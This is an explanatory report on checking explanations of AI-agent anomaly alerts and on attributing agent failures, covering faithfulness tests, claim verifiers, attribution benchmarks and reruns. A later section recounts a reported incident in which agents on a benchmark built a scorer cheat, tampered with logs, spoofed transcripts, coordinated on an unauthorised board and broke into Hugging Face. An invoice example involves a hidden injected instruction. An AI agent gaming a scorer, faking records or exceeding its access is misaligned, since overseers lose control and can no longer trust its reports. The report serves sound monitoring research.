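| Cited calls | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score of these alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `update_bank_details` | 5.7 | 5.5 | 0 | 11.2 |
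| `update_bank_details`, `schedule_payment` | 0.0 | 11.2 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| `lookup_vendor`, `update_bank_details` | 10.0 | 1.2 | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| `read_invoice`, `lookup_vendor` | 2.8 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 11.2 |
| `lookup_vendor`, `update_bank_details`, `schedule_payment` | 0 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| All four | 0 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 0 |

Explanations A and B in the previous section both cite all four calls, so they would score perfectly on both measures without singling out any call. The scores are informative only when an explanation has to be selective. A fair test therefore compares the cited events with other sets of the same size. Four calls form six possible pairs, with an average comprehensiveness of 5.1 bits. The pair containing the bank change and the payment scores 11.2 bits, well above that average.

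In the third row, removing the vendor lookup and the bank change lowers the score by only 1.2 bits, although the step between them contributed 8.4 of the 11.2 bits. The removal creates a new anomaly because the payment now comes straight after the reading of the invoice, which never happened in the 1,000 past runs. The fourth row has the opposite problem. Reading an invoice and looking up a vendor are ordinary, but these two calls appear to matter a lot because removing the lookup also removes the rare step that followed it. The mistake is visible in the second measure, where the two calls alone score almost nothing.

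Replacing an event with a normal one disrupts the run less than deleting it. If `check_order` replaces `update_bank_details`, the result is an ordinary run with a score of about 0.05 bits, so this one substitution removes nearly all of the alert's score. A tester can also add an event, which is the only way to test an explanation that attributes the alert to a missing event. The claim about the order check failed this test above. However, someone has to decide what a normal run would have contained at that point, and different choices can give different results.

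The tests also check only whether the cited events mattered, not what the explanation says about them. "The bank change was rare" and "the bank change was against the rules" get the same score because they cite the same call, even though this detector has no information about rules. An explainer can pass by luck on a single alert, so a company would want results from a few hundred.

Computing time is rarely an obstacle. LumiMAS's combined detector could score a dozen altered copies of a run in under a second. Making the copies is harder. Many of the detector's features, such as total duration, describe a whole agent, so anyone who deletes a call also has to decide how much time and how many tokens to subtract.

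### Attention as an explanation

In *Walk the Talk*, He, Jia and colleagues (2025) ran a removal test on detectors for ordinary computer logs. These detectors use attention, and AnomalyExplainerBot writes its reports from attention weights. The researchers surveyed engineers who keep services running at a large cloud provider, and concluded that the engineers wanted to know whether the detector had found the event at the root of the problem and whether its verdict depended on the events it treated as most important. The paper calls the two together "diagnostic faithfulness".

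For the first question, the researchers ranked the events in each anomalous sequence by attention and checked how often the true root cause ranked first or in the top five. For the second, they removed the event with the most attention and scored the sequence again. The "support rate" is the share of cases in which the removed event had supported the verdict. The table gives the results on logs from Thunderbird, a supercomputer. FaithLog is the researchers' own detector.

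| Detector | Root cause ranked first | Root cause in first five | Support rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogRobust | 17.2% | 43.1% | 71.4% |
| PLELog | 17.4% | 38.4% | 70.7% |
| NeuralLog | 13.6% | 53.5% | 40.4% |
| SwissLog | 6.7% | 29.5% | 62.8% |
| Average of these four | 13.7% | 41.1% | 61.3% |
| FaithLog | 34.1% | 55.9% | 82.7% |

(One passage counts a rise in confidence after the removal as support, which would be backwards. FaithLog's training rewards a fall in confidence and its support rate goes up, so the published rates presumably count falls.)

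The support rates are a problem for reports based on attention, because in almost four cases out of ten, the event with the most attention didn't support the verdict. Even the 61% rate may overstate the support, since it counts only the direction of the change, so a fall in confidence from 0.99 to 0.98 counts as much as a fall to 0.10. The paper also doesn't give the rate for removing a random event, so it is hard to say how much better than chance 61% is.

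The figures for root causes don't fully support He and colleagues' conclusion that the alerts have nothing to do with the actual causes. If attention is a poor guide to what a detector relies on, as the support rates suggest, a low rank for the root cause can't show that the detector ignored it. The first question also isn't strictly about faithfulness. A detector may raise an alert because of an irrelevant event and give that event the most attention, in which case its attention would accurately reflect what it relied on. Thunderbird was also the hardest of the paper's three datasets. On the other two, the four existing detectors ranked the root cause first in 32 to 52% of cases.

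FaithLog tries to fix both problems in training. It learns a score for each event by requiring the highest-scoring event in an anomalous sequence to score higher than any event in a normal one. It then pulls the attention weights towards those scores. This requires labels for whole sequences but not for root causes. FaithLog also removes the top event during training and minimises 1 + *p*′ − *p*, where *p* is the detector's confidence before the removal and *p*′ is its confidence afterwards.

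This second part trains the model on the same test that the support rate measures, so a high rate is unsurprising. The gain in finding root causes is better evidence, because training didn't use those labels. The gain was large on Thunderbird but only six percentage points on the industrial dataset, where FaithLog reached 58% and the best existing detector 52%. The paper doesn't report how well FaithLog detects anomalies, so readers can't tell whether making its attention more faithful made detection worse.

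### Checking what the agent did

What the agent did is the easiest part to verify. A program or a person splits the explanation into single claims and compares each with the numbered entries of the log. Explanation B, which accused the agent of an unapproved change, splits like this:

| Claim | Where to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent replaced vendor 2207's stored account. | Entries 5 and 7 | Supported |
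| It scheduled a payment of 4,180 euros. | Entry 9 | Supported |
| The payment was for the new account. | Entries 7 and 9 | Supported |
| It did not call `check_order`. | All tool calls in the run | Supported |
| Nobody had approved the change. | None, as the log does not record approvals | Cannot tell |
| The agent bypassed the approval process. | None, for the same reason | Cannot tell |

The result depends heavily on how the explanation is split into claims. If "made an unapproved change" remains one claim, a checker may match it with entry 7 and pass it. The checker can detect the false accusation only if "unapproved" is a separate claim.

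Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues (2026), in *ProvenanceGuard*, automate this kind of check for the answers that agents give to their users. Their system reads logs of agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and keeps the output of every tool call separate. It works in five steps:

1. A model splits the answer into claims and keeps all numbers, dates and names exactly as they are.
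2. The system compares the embedding of each claim with the average embedding of each tool output, and picks the closest output as the likely source.
3. A natural language inference model, which is a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, labels the claim as supported, contradicted or neither.
4. A small classifier combines this label with other signals, such as shared words and missing numbers, into a probability that the source supports the claim. The system blocks claims below 0.65.
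5. If the answer names a source, the system checks that it is the right one.

The last step catches an error that other checkers miss. In the paper's example, an answer attributes a finding about a drug's effect on mortality to a patient's chart, when it comes from a published trial. A checker that searches all the evidence at once finds the trial and passes the claim. The same could happen with the invoice agent if an explanation stated that the vendor database listed ACCOUNT_B. That account does appear in the log, but in the invoice. The database listed ACCOUNT_A, and that mismatch is the reason for suspicion.

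On 361 claims from medical answers, with labels checked by human experts, ProvenanceGuard had a recall of 0.993 and a precision of 0.673. It blocked 138 of the 139 bad claims, but also 67 of the 222 good ones. At that rate, if its errors were independent, an explanation with six correct claims would pass untouched about 12% of the time. The system can also rewrite an answer and check it again. It blocked 173 of the 281 answers in the full collection. All 173 were counted as resolved after this loop, but in 144 cases the system fell back on a cautious reply. For an alert, it would be more useful to leave a doubtful claim in place and mark it as unconfirmed.

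ProvenanceGuard's F1 was 0.802. MiniCheck, the best checker that ignores sources, reached 0.783, which is well inside the margin of error (0.664 to 0.900). Blocking every claim would give 0.556. ProvenanceGuard's main addition is its source check, which caught all 50 wrong attributions that the researchers planted. But on a harder set with many similar sources, the system got both the source and its relation to the claim right only 22.9% of the time. A log with forty nearly identical vendor lookups would pose the same difficulty.

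An explainer can avoid that search by stating where the evidence is. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a Scale AI system that decides whether an agent's work meets a list of criteria. An investigating model proposes claims, each with a type and an exact location in the log or in the final state of the agent's environment. A separate verifier fetches the content from that location and rejects the claim if it can't retrieve it. If the claim is about a stored value, the verifier mechanically compares the claimed value with the stored one. If the claim needs interpretation, another model decides whether the content supports it. This model sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's reasoning can't affect its decision.

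With GPT-5.6 Sol, SAURON reached an F1 of 0.96 on 2,586 criteria that people had labelled, from 100 runs of a personal assistant. The best competing method, which could inspect the final state but not the log, reached 0.92. A judge that read only the agent's final response reached 0.65, so the response alone was a poor guide to whether the agent had met the criteria. In a second test, on 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs, SAURON detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. The team had planted those faults, which usually makes them easier to find than natural ones. The main test cost about $298, or 12 cents per criterion, which is affordable for alerts but not for every run.

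When SAURON's budget runs out, it counts every undecided criterion as not met. That rule is sensible for grading work, but it would need to change for explanations, because a claim that nobody has managed to check may still be true. The last two rows of the table above need their own result, "cannot tell", because the clerk should telephone in those cases, whereas they should ignore a claim marked "false".

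*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) shows that a checker can be much less accurate outside its benchmark. The software compares an agent's account of its actions with receipts from a separate program that records the tool calls. It was right on 93.2% of 250 stored runs and 76.7% of 60 runs with planted faults in live tool traffic. In the live runs, it caught 25 of the 26 false accounts but rejected 13 of the 34 true ones. Sixty runs is a small sample, but ProvenanceGuard also missed few false claims and rejected many true ones.

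A checker can also look for words that an explanation has added. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests whether a restated claim and the original imply each other. In the invoice alert, "the agent made an unapproved change" implies "the agent made a change", but the reverse isn't true. The explanation has added "unapproved" to what the log entry says, and a reviewer can ask where that came from.

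Even a perfect checker of this kind would not show whether an action was approved. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing, separates links between claims and evidence from links between actions and the authority for them. The invoice log has enough information to establish the first kind of link, but not the second, because it doesn't record approvals.

### Why the agent did it

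The log supports part of the claim about the agent's reasons. It shows that the new account number probably came from the invoice, but not why the agent stored the number. The agent may have obeyed a hidden instruction, or it may have assumed that the invoice was more up to date than the database.

A record of the agent's reasoning would help if there were one. Wang and colleagues count reasoning as logged only if the record contains an explicit plan or rationale; prompts, replies and actions alone don't count. But a rationale is itself a claim by a model. A checker can confirm that the agent wrote "the vendor has changed banks", but not that this thought led to the agent's action. Testing that requires running the agent again with a different invoice.

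Until then, the explanation should mark the claim as an inference. *TRACER* (2026) describes a format that would suit this, in which the agent links each sentence to the tool call and exact text it is based on, and labels how the sentence relates to that text, for instance as a quotation or a compression. A sentence about motive would fit neither label, since no tool output contains the agent's motive.

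### How people rated LumiMAS's explanations

Instead of testing explanations against the detector or the log, researchers can ask people how good they are. Solomon and colleagues did this for LumiMAS, after scoring its explanations with automated rules. Both ratings used the same three headings:

- pattern detection (0 to 4 points), for identifying the pattern behind the anomaly;
- evidence quality (0 to 3), for the strength of the justification and its references to the context;
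- completeness (0 to 3), for including both the type of failure and its origin.

The explanations scored an average of 7.5 out of 10 under the rules. Three experts then rated a subset, and their average was 7.3. The paper presents the experts' ratings as confirmation of the rule-based scores, but the scores for each type of failure do not support that.

| Failure | Automated rules | Experts |
|---|---|---|
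| Direct injection | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Indirect injection | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| Hallucination | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Memory poisoning | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Bias | 6.9 | 7.6 |

The experts gave their lowest rating to the type that the rules rated highest, and vice versa. Across the five types, the correlation between the two ratings is −0.82. Five averages are too few to prove that the rules and the experts disagree, and the experts' scores hardly vary, but nothing in the table suggests that the rules measure what the experts valued. The paper doesn't state how many explanations the experts rated or how far they agreed with one another.

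A bigger problem is that the experts were given the correct label for each case, along with an excerpt from the log and the explanation, so they were judging how well the explanation fitted an answer they already knew. A clerk doesn't know the answer and has to decide from the explanation and the log whether the label is right. We can't tell from the ratings whether the experts would have spotted a wrong explanation without being given the correct label.

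Some of the explanations were probably wrong, since the classifier mislabelled most cases of hallucination, indirect injection and memory poisoning, as the previous section described. Yet explanations of these failures scored between 7.0 and 7.8. The sample may have contained mainly correctly labelled cases, or the explanations may have described the failure correctly under the wrong label. The scoring may also be too generous. An explanation earns the completeness points by including a type and an origin, even if they are wrong. One that described the wrong failure clearly and fully could lose all four points for pattern detection and still score close to six.

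The two ratings also don't test whether an explanation is faithful to the detector. The "pattern" in the first heading is the fault the researchers planted, so an explanation that named it would have received full marks even if the autoencoder had reacted to something else.

### Would a reviewer notice a wrong explanation?

The people who read explanations of alerts are often the least experienced analysts. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025), junior analysts on the teams that watch company networks for attacks dismiss false positives and pass the remaining alerts to more senior colleagues, who investigate in depth. Habibzadeh and colleagues expect language models to relieve overworked analysts, partly by explaining alerts in plain language.

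In such a team, the two kinds of error have very different consequences. If an explanation makes a harmless run look like an attack, a senior analyst loses some time and probably finds the mistake. If it makes an attack look harmless, the junior analyst closes the alert and nobody looks at it again. A study of reviewers should therefore report the two kinds of error separately.

A test of explanations also needs to include wrong ones on purpose, because average accuracy can hide the harm they do. Suppose, as an invented example, that clerks who see only the log decide correctly on 70% of invoice alerts. With a correct explanation they are right 90% of the time, and with a wrong one 30% of the time, because many of them follow it. If nine explanations in ten are correct, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%, which is 14 points higher than without explanations. But on the alerts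 with wrong explanations, clerks do 40 points worse than with no help, and this loss is a measure of over-reliance. If fewer than two-thirds of the explanations were correct, the clerks would decide more accurately without any.

Decision time can be misleading in the same way. If clerks decide faster with explanations, they may be using the explanations to find the right log entries sooner, or they may have stopped opening the log. Recording which entries each clerk opens would help distinguish these two cases.

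Such a study needs about 96 decisions on wrong explanations to measure, to within ten percentage points, how often clerks follow them. If one explanation in ten is wrong, as in the example, that takes about 960 decisions in total, and more if each clerk makes many of them. Making half of the explanations wrong would cut the total to 192, but people who see that many wrong explanations become suspicious and would catch more errors in the study than at work. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, described earlier, was closer to normal conditions because it included only one dangerous command per session, although it tested permission requests rather than explanations.

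A company could run a small version of this test on its own alerts. It would take old cases whose outcome it knows and change one detail in some of the explanations, for example by adding the word "unapproved", swapping the two account numbers or reversing the order of two calls. Clerks would then review these cases with the log but without the answer. An automatic checker should catch the swapped accounts and the reversed calls, because the log entries contradict them. The word "unapproved" would be harder for the clerks to catch, because no log entry contradicts it.

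## Can a model find the step and the cause behind an agent's behaviour?

When an agent pays the wrong firm, its owner wants to know which step to fix. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a run to go wrong.

In the earlier example of the invoice from a printing firm, the agent reads the invoice correctly in step 1. In step 2, it looks up a different firm with a similar name. In step 3, it checks for an order, finds that this firm has none, and carries on anyway. In step 4, it pays the wrong firm. A correct action at step 2, 3 or 4 could have made the run succeed, so it isn't obvious which step caused the failure.

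Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, choose by looking for the decisive error. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to fit, would turn the failed run into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts:

*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which *Z*(run) = 1 and *Z*(run with step *t* corrected) = 0

where *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Here the decisive error is step 2. The definition is less precise than it looks, because it depends on what happens after the correction. If every later step is also made correct, even an early slip that the agent would have noticed and repaired can count as decisive. If the agent itself continues from the corrected step, it may make a new mistake and fail again.

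### The Who&When labels

Who&When, which the same paper introduced, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents trying to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a five-agent team designed by people, and the longest has 130 steps.

Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels, and the group discussed these until everyone agreed. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same steps in three ways. In the first, it read the whole run at once. In the second, it read one step at a time until it found a mistake. In the third, it read the run in halves, chose the half it judged to contain the mistake, and repeated the process on that half.

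In the table, the first figure in each pair is the accuracy when GPT-4o also had the correct answer to the team's question, and the second is the accuracy without it.

| How GPT-4o read the run | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, generated teams | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run at once | 55.2% / 53.4% | 12.5% / 13.5% | 5.3% / 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 34.5% / 32.8% | 25.5% / 15.3% | 7.0% / 8.8% |
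| Repeated halving | 51.7% / 36.2% | 24.0% / 16.6% | 6.9% / 6.9% |
| Random guess | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

The best step accuracies were 25.5% for the generated teams and 8.8% for Magentic-One, or about five of the 58 runs. Later papers quote these figures as the starting point for the field, although the model was given the correct answer only for the first. The paper states that giving the answer helped in every case, but its table shows that doing so lowered accuracy in two cases and made no difference in a third.

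Reading the whole run worked best for finding the agent, probably because that task requires comparing what several agents did. This method was poor at finding the exact step. Accuracy fell as runs got longer, and was close to zero for all three methods on runs of more than 90 steps.

A model can help a reviewer even when the step it names is slightly off. After reading each Magentic-One run in full, GPT-4o named a step within five steps of the labelled one 43% of the time. A reviewer could check the named step and the five on either side, but would have to look elsewhere in more than half of the runs.

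### Newer methods

Labels from experts are slow to collect, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) created more than 2,000 automatically in *AgenTracer*. For a failed run, the language model DeepSeek-R1 proposes a small correction to the first step, and the agents continue from there. If they still fail, it tries the second step, and so on until a rerun succeeds. The step corrected in that rerun becomes the label. For a successful run, the model corrupts a step and labels it as the cause if the rerun fails.

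DeepSeek-R1 has access to the right answer when it proposes a correction. It is instructed not to reveal the full solution, but even a hint might make a run succeed when the original step was fine. Some labels may therefore point to a step before the actual error.

The researchers used these runs to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Half of the reward was for naming the right agent and half for the step. The step reward was

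exp(−(named step − labelled step)² / 2)

This gives 1 for the exact step, 0.61 for a step next to it and 0.14 for a step two away, so the model also learns from near misses. The table shows its step accuracy on Who&When, with and without the correct answer, as before.

| Model | Generated teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 4.0% / 5.6% | 1.7% / 3.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.5% / 21.9% | 3.4% / 3.4% |
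| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.3% / 29.5% | 13.3% / 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.7% / 38.8% | 17.2% / 19.0% |
| AgenTracer | 42.9% / 37.3% | 20.7% / 20.7% |

Training improved the small model a lot. The evidence is weaker for the claim that AgenTracer consistently beats much larger models. When the models weren't given the answer, Claude Sonnet 4 did better on the generated teams, and on Magentic-One the difference between 20.7% and 19.0% amounts to one run. AgenTracer's main practical advantage is that a company can run it on its own computers.

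RAFFLES, a 2026 system, has since named the correct step in 51.6% of runs by the generated teams and 27.6% of Magentic-One runs. Another system, CHIEF, has reached 29.3% on Magentic-One. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* lists no higher figure for either group, so even the best method it lists names the wrong step in about seven of ten Magentic-One runs.

Some of these apparent errors may be problems with the labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 29 Magentic-One runs on questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and judged the label uncertain in 14. Some runs contained several separate attempts, each with its own mistake. In others, one agent had given a bad instruction and another had carried it out badly. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

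GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels that the reviewers considered certain and 7% of the uncertain ones. The researchers noticed the problem while comparing model answers with the labels, so they may have been more likely to doubt labels that the models had missed. But the experts who wrote the labels had also been unsure about many of them.

Changing the prompt can also improve accuracy without any training. Numbering the steps and including the annotators' guidance raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the Magentic-One runs from 6% to 24%, slightly above AgenTracer's 20.7%.

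### A rule that always names the last step

*Structural Baselines* compares attribution methods with rules that ignore the run's contents. Its main data are failed runs on τ-bench, the simulated airline and shop service desk described earlier. On three sets of runs by Llama models, a rule that always named the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, more often than any attribution method tested on those sets.

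The rule does well because of how the paper labels runs in which the agent gave up. Suppose the invoice agent reads an invoice and then stops without paying. A person could still complete the task, so no single action made success impossible. The paper therefore labels the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

τ-bench judges success by the final state of a database, so the researchers could measure how many failures had a real point of no return. They replayed each run and checked after every step whether the correct actions could still produce the right state. The decisive step is the first one after which they no longer can. In the printing firm example, this would be the payment in step 4, if it can't be reversed, whereas the Who&When definition picks step 2.

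Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such a step. The 67 to 96% figures come from a different set of runs, but the share was similar (39 of 257, or 15%) in an earlier collection that includes those runs. On 38 failures with a confirmed step, the best position rule was right 44% of the time and random guessing 43%. The last-step rule had therefore succeeded because of the labelling convention.

The share of failures with a point of no return depends heavily on the task. On a newer version of the benchmark, it was 63% in tasks with shop customers and 87% in tasks with telecom customers. For a coding agent, it was 8% or 52%, depending on how the researchers defined a repairable state.

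### Correcting a score for position

The paper's remedy is to subtract the accuracy of the best position rule from the method's accuracy:

lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule

Each rule always names the same step, either the first, the middle or the last. The researchers choose the best rule on a random half of the runs and measure it on the other half, so that luck in the choice doesn't inflate its score. They repeat this with many random splits.

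Suppose a company has 20 failed invoice runs of five steps each, and the labelled step is the last one in 14 of them. A rule that always picks the last step is right 70% of the time. A method that finds the right step in 15 runs has an accuracy of 75%, but its lift over that rule is only 5 points. In another 20 runs, each of the five steps is the labelled one four times, so a rule that always picks the same step is right 20% of the time. A method that finds the right step in ten of these runs has a lower accuracy, 50%, but a lift of 30 points. The 30-point lift is much better evidence that a method can identify the step from what happened in the run, because the 5-point lift comes from one extra correct run, which could easily be chance.

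The next table applies the correction to published results on Who&When. The best position rule is to name the first step for the generated teams (15.9%) and the last step for Magentic-One (12.1%).

| Method | Runs | Accuracy | Lift in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Generated teams | 51.6% | +35.7 | 25 to 46 |
| AgenTracer, with answer | Generated teams | 42.9% | +27.0 | 16 to 37 |
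| CORRECT | Generated teams | 38.1% | +22.2 | 12 to 33 |
| AgenTracer, without answer | Generated teams | 37.3% | +21.4 | 11 to 32 |
| Best original method | Generated teams | 25.4% | +9.5 | −1 to 19 |
| CHIEF | Magentic-One | 29.3% | +17.2 | 2 to 31 |
| RAFFLES | Magentic-One | 27.6% | +15.5 | 2 to 29 |
| AgenTracer | Magentic-One | 20.7% | +8.6 | −5 to 21 |
| CORRECT | Magentic-One | 17.2% | +5.1 | −7 to 17 |
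| Best original method | Magentic-One | 8.6% | −3.4 | −14 to 7 |

RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT are clearly better than a fixed rule on the generated teams. On Magentic-One, only CHIEF and RAFFLES are clearly better than the rule, and the intervals for their advantage almost reach zero. The original paper's best method isn't clearly better than the rule on either part.

The result also depends on which rules are allowed. A rule that always names the second step is right 26% of the time on the generated teams, slightly more often than the best original method. The three newer systems still beat this rule by at least 11 percentage points.

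A method may have a low lift partly because it interprets the question differently. On longer τ-bench runs, GPT-4o often named one of the first two steps, apparently because it picked the root of the problem rather than the point where the agent gave up. When the researchers told another model, Mistral-Small-24B, that giving up counted as the decisive step, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on another. It was still less accurate than the last-step rule, but much of its original error came from interpreting the question differently.

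Subtracting a baseline also can't correct for questions that have more than one good answer. In TRAIL, another collection of agent runs, annotators marked an average of four errors per run, and 81% of runs had more than one. A benchmark that accepts only one error per run will count some reasonable answers as wrong.

### Changing a step and running the rest again

A more direct test is to correct the suspected step, let the agents continue from there, and see whether the outcome changes. DoVer, the system described by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, does this automatically:

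1. It divides a failed run into separate attempts, each starting when the agents make a new plan.
2. A language model names a suspected step in each attempt and gives a reason.
3. The model turns this suspicion into an edit, such as a clearer instruction from the agent that coordinates the team.
4. The system restores the state from just before that step, applies the edit and runs the rest three times.

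A suspicion counts as *validated* if at least two of the three reruns succeed. When fewer succeed but the agents follow the edit in at least two reruns, the suspicion is *partially validated* if they reach roughly one more milestone toward the goal and *refuted* if they don't. All other cases are *inconclusive*, usually because the agents didn't follow the edit.

| Tasks | Edits tested | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
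|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, from AssistantBench | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| Who&When, from GAIA | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| Total | 234 | 49 | 16 | 46 | 123 |

After the edits, 18% of reruns succeeded on the two Who&When sets, and 28% on the easier tasks. On school mathematics problems with a different team of agents, 49% succeeded.

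More than half of the results in the table are inconclusive, although the researchers conclude that DoVer verifies or falsifies most hypotheses. In one case, the edit required the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that. The researchers later added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files. DoVer's edits then solved three of the previously inconclusive cases. An inconclusive result can therefore help a developer even if it doesn't identify the cause.

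One refuted suspicion was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The edit was an instruction to open the file, but the agent already had it open, and the reruns failed as before. An explainer that had only read the log might have confidently given the same wrong diagnosis, and nobody would have tested it.

### What a successful rerun leaves open

Agents can behave differently each time, so a rerun may succeed by chance. If an unedited rerun succeeds with probability *p*, an edit that does nothing will still count as validated with probability

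3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

This is about 2% if *p* is 9%, but 22% if *p* is 30%. The DoVer data give a rough idea of *p*. Magentic-One had failed all 57 Who&When tasks in the table when the dataset was made, but solved five of them (9%) when the researchers reran it from the start. They tested the edits on the tasks it failed again, which were probably harder, and 18% of the edited reruns succeeded, so the edits probably helped. For a single failure, the best control is to restart the run from the same point several times without an edit and compare the results.

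Also, a successful rerun shows only that the edit was enough to fix the run. In the printing firm example, the owner could tell the agent to compare the firm's name in step 2, or to stop in step 3 if there is no order. Either edit would prevent the wrong payment. For this reason, Ma, Zhang and colleagues measure whether an edit repairs the run rather than whether it matches a single labelled step. The owner may want to fix both steps, since the order check would also catch other mistakes.

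An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. If someone suspects that the agent misread the invoice and tells it to "read the invoice again and check the vendor carefully", the rerun may succeed because of the instruction to check the vendor. Small edits are easier to interpret because they change fewer things at once.

Reruns can have side effects. Replaying the invoice run on the live system might pay the firm twice, so the company needs a test copy of the bank connection and of the vendor database as it was that day. An ordinary log doesn't contain enough information to recreate them. The DoVer team couldn't use the published Who&When logs and had to collect new runs with a saved state at every step. Adding the ability to save these states to the two agent frameworks took considerable engineering work.

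The computation needed for reruns rises quickly with the length of the run. The 234 edits in the table required 702 partial reruns. AgenTracer's method of correcting one step after another takes even more computation, because a 50-step run could need 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 new steps, the equivalent of about 25 full runs. AgenTracer uses this method only to create training data. A company could similarly limit reruns to serious or recurring failures.

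### From the step to the motive

Finding the step doesn't explain why the agent took it. As the previous section explained, the log of the suspicious invoice run can't show whether the agent changed the vendor's account because of a hidden instruction or because it assumed the invoice was more up to date than the database. But the two explanations predict different behaviour if the invoice changes.

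| Invoice used in the rerun | If the agent follows the instruction | If the agent trusts the newer number |
|---|---|---|
| New account and hidden instruction | Changes the account | Changes the account |
| New account, no instruction | Leaves the account alone | Changes the account |

Suppose the company runs the agent on a test system 20 times with the instruction and 20 times without it. If the agent changes the account in 19 runs with the instruction and in one without it, the instruction almost certainly caused the change. If it changes the account in 19 runs of both versions, the instruction made no visible difference, and the company should look at how the agent handles conflicting records. "Motive" here means only the goal or consideration that best predicts what the agent does when its circumstances change, whether or not the agent has wishes of its own.

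The agent's written reasoning may point to one explanation or the other, but whether such reasoning can be trusted is a separate problem.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 incident mentioned earlier, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, is a much larger case that shows how hard it can be to establish a motive from records. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which a program called the scorer decides whether a solution counts.

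At first, OpenAI reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, concluded in August that the agents had instead wanted to understand how the scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's premises over six days, concentrating on the period from 7 to 13 July. The opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, states that OpenAI removed no further information important to the conclusions, except where the report mentions it. Readers have to rely on the investigators for this because OpenAI controlled access to the records.

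The order of events supports the finding about the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. Agents that already had a cheat would have had less use for the answers but would still have needed to know what the scorer checked. Their later behaviour therefore fits an interest in the scorer better than a search for solutions. The two motives can overlap, though, because a stolen solution might also reveal what the scorer accepts.

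The investigators had transcripts of what the agents did and the messages they had sent one another. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Such messages can be better evidence of a goal than an agent's later account, because the agents used them to coordinate their work. But with so many agents, a finding about the main motive may not apply to every one.

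The amount of text is also a problem. At 20 seconds per message, reading the board once would take about 390 hours. Three people working ten hours a day for six days would have only 180 hours, and the investigators also had transcripts to read. An investigation of this size has to rely on searches, samples or summaries, so its conclusions depend partly on how the investigators chose what to read. A language model could search all the messages, but if asked only for evidence about the scorer, it might leave out messages about stealing answers. A fairer approach would be to search for evidence of both motives and have people read a random sample of the messages the search didn't return.

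According to noze, 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, or faked. The checks described in the previous section would miss this, because if an explainer accurately summarises a faked transcript, every claim will match the cited entry and a checker will pass the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues warn that detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence, and here some of the detail was false. Investigators therefore need to compare transcripts with records that the agents can't change, such as those of a gateway outside their environment.

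In principle, a rerun could test the motive here too. Researchers could put new agents in a sealed copy of the environment and give some the scorer's code and others the benchmark's solutions. If the agents with the code stopped trying to break out and the others didn't, that would support METR's conclusion. Such a test would be expensive and need very strong containment, and the new agents might never attempt an attack.

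The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones, including how training and the conditions of use produced them. METR would prefer independent researchers to do this work or at least review it. An incident log can't show what the agents learned in training, so investigators would also need access to training records and the model itself.

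## What goes wrong when one model explains another?

Even independent investigators would need language models to read most of the records in a case like the Hugging Face attack. The model that reads a log is often trained on much of the same text as the agent's model, and with similar methods, so it may misunderstand a situation in the same way the agent did.

### Shared mistakes

Suppose the invoice agent confuses two vendors with similar names and pays the wrong one. An explainer built on a similar model may confuse them too, and write that the agent paid the right vendor. If a second model checks the explanation and makes the same mistake, the clerk receives a false explanation on which both models agree.

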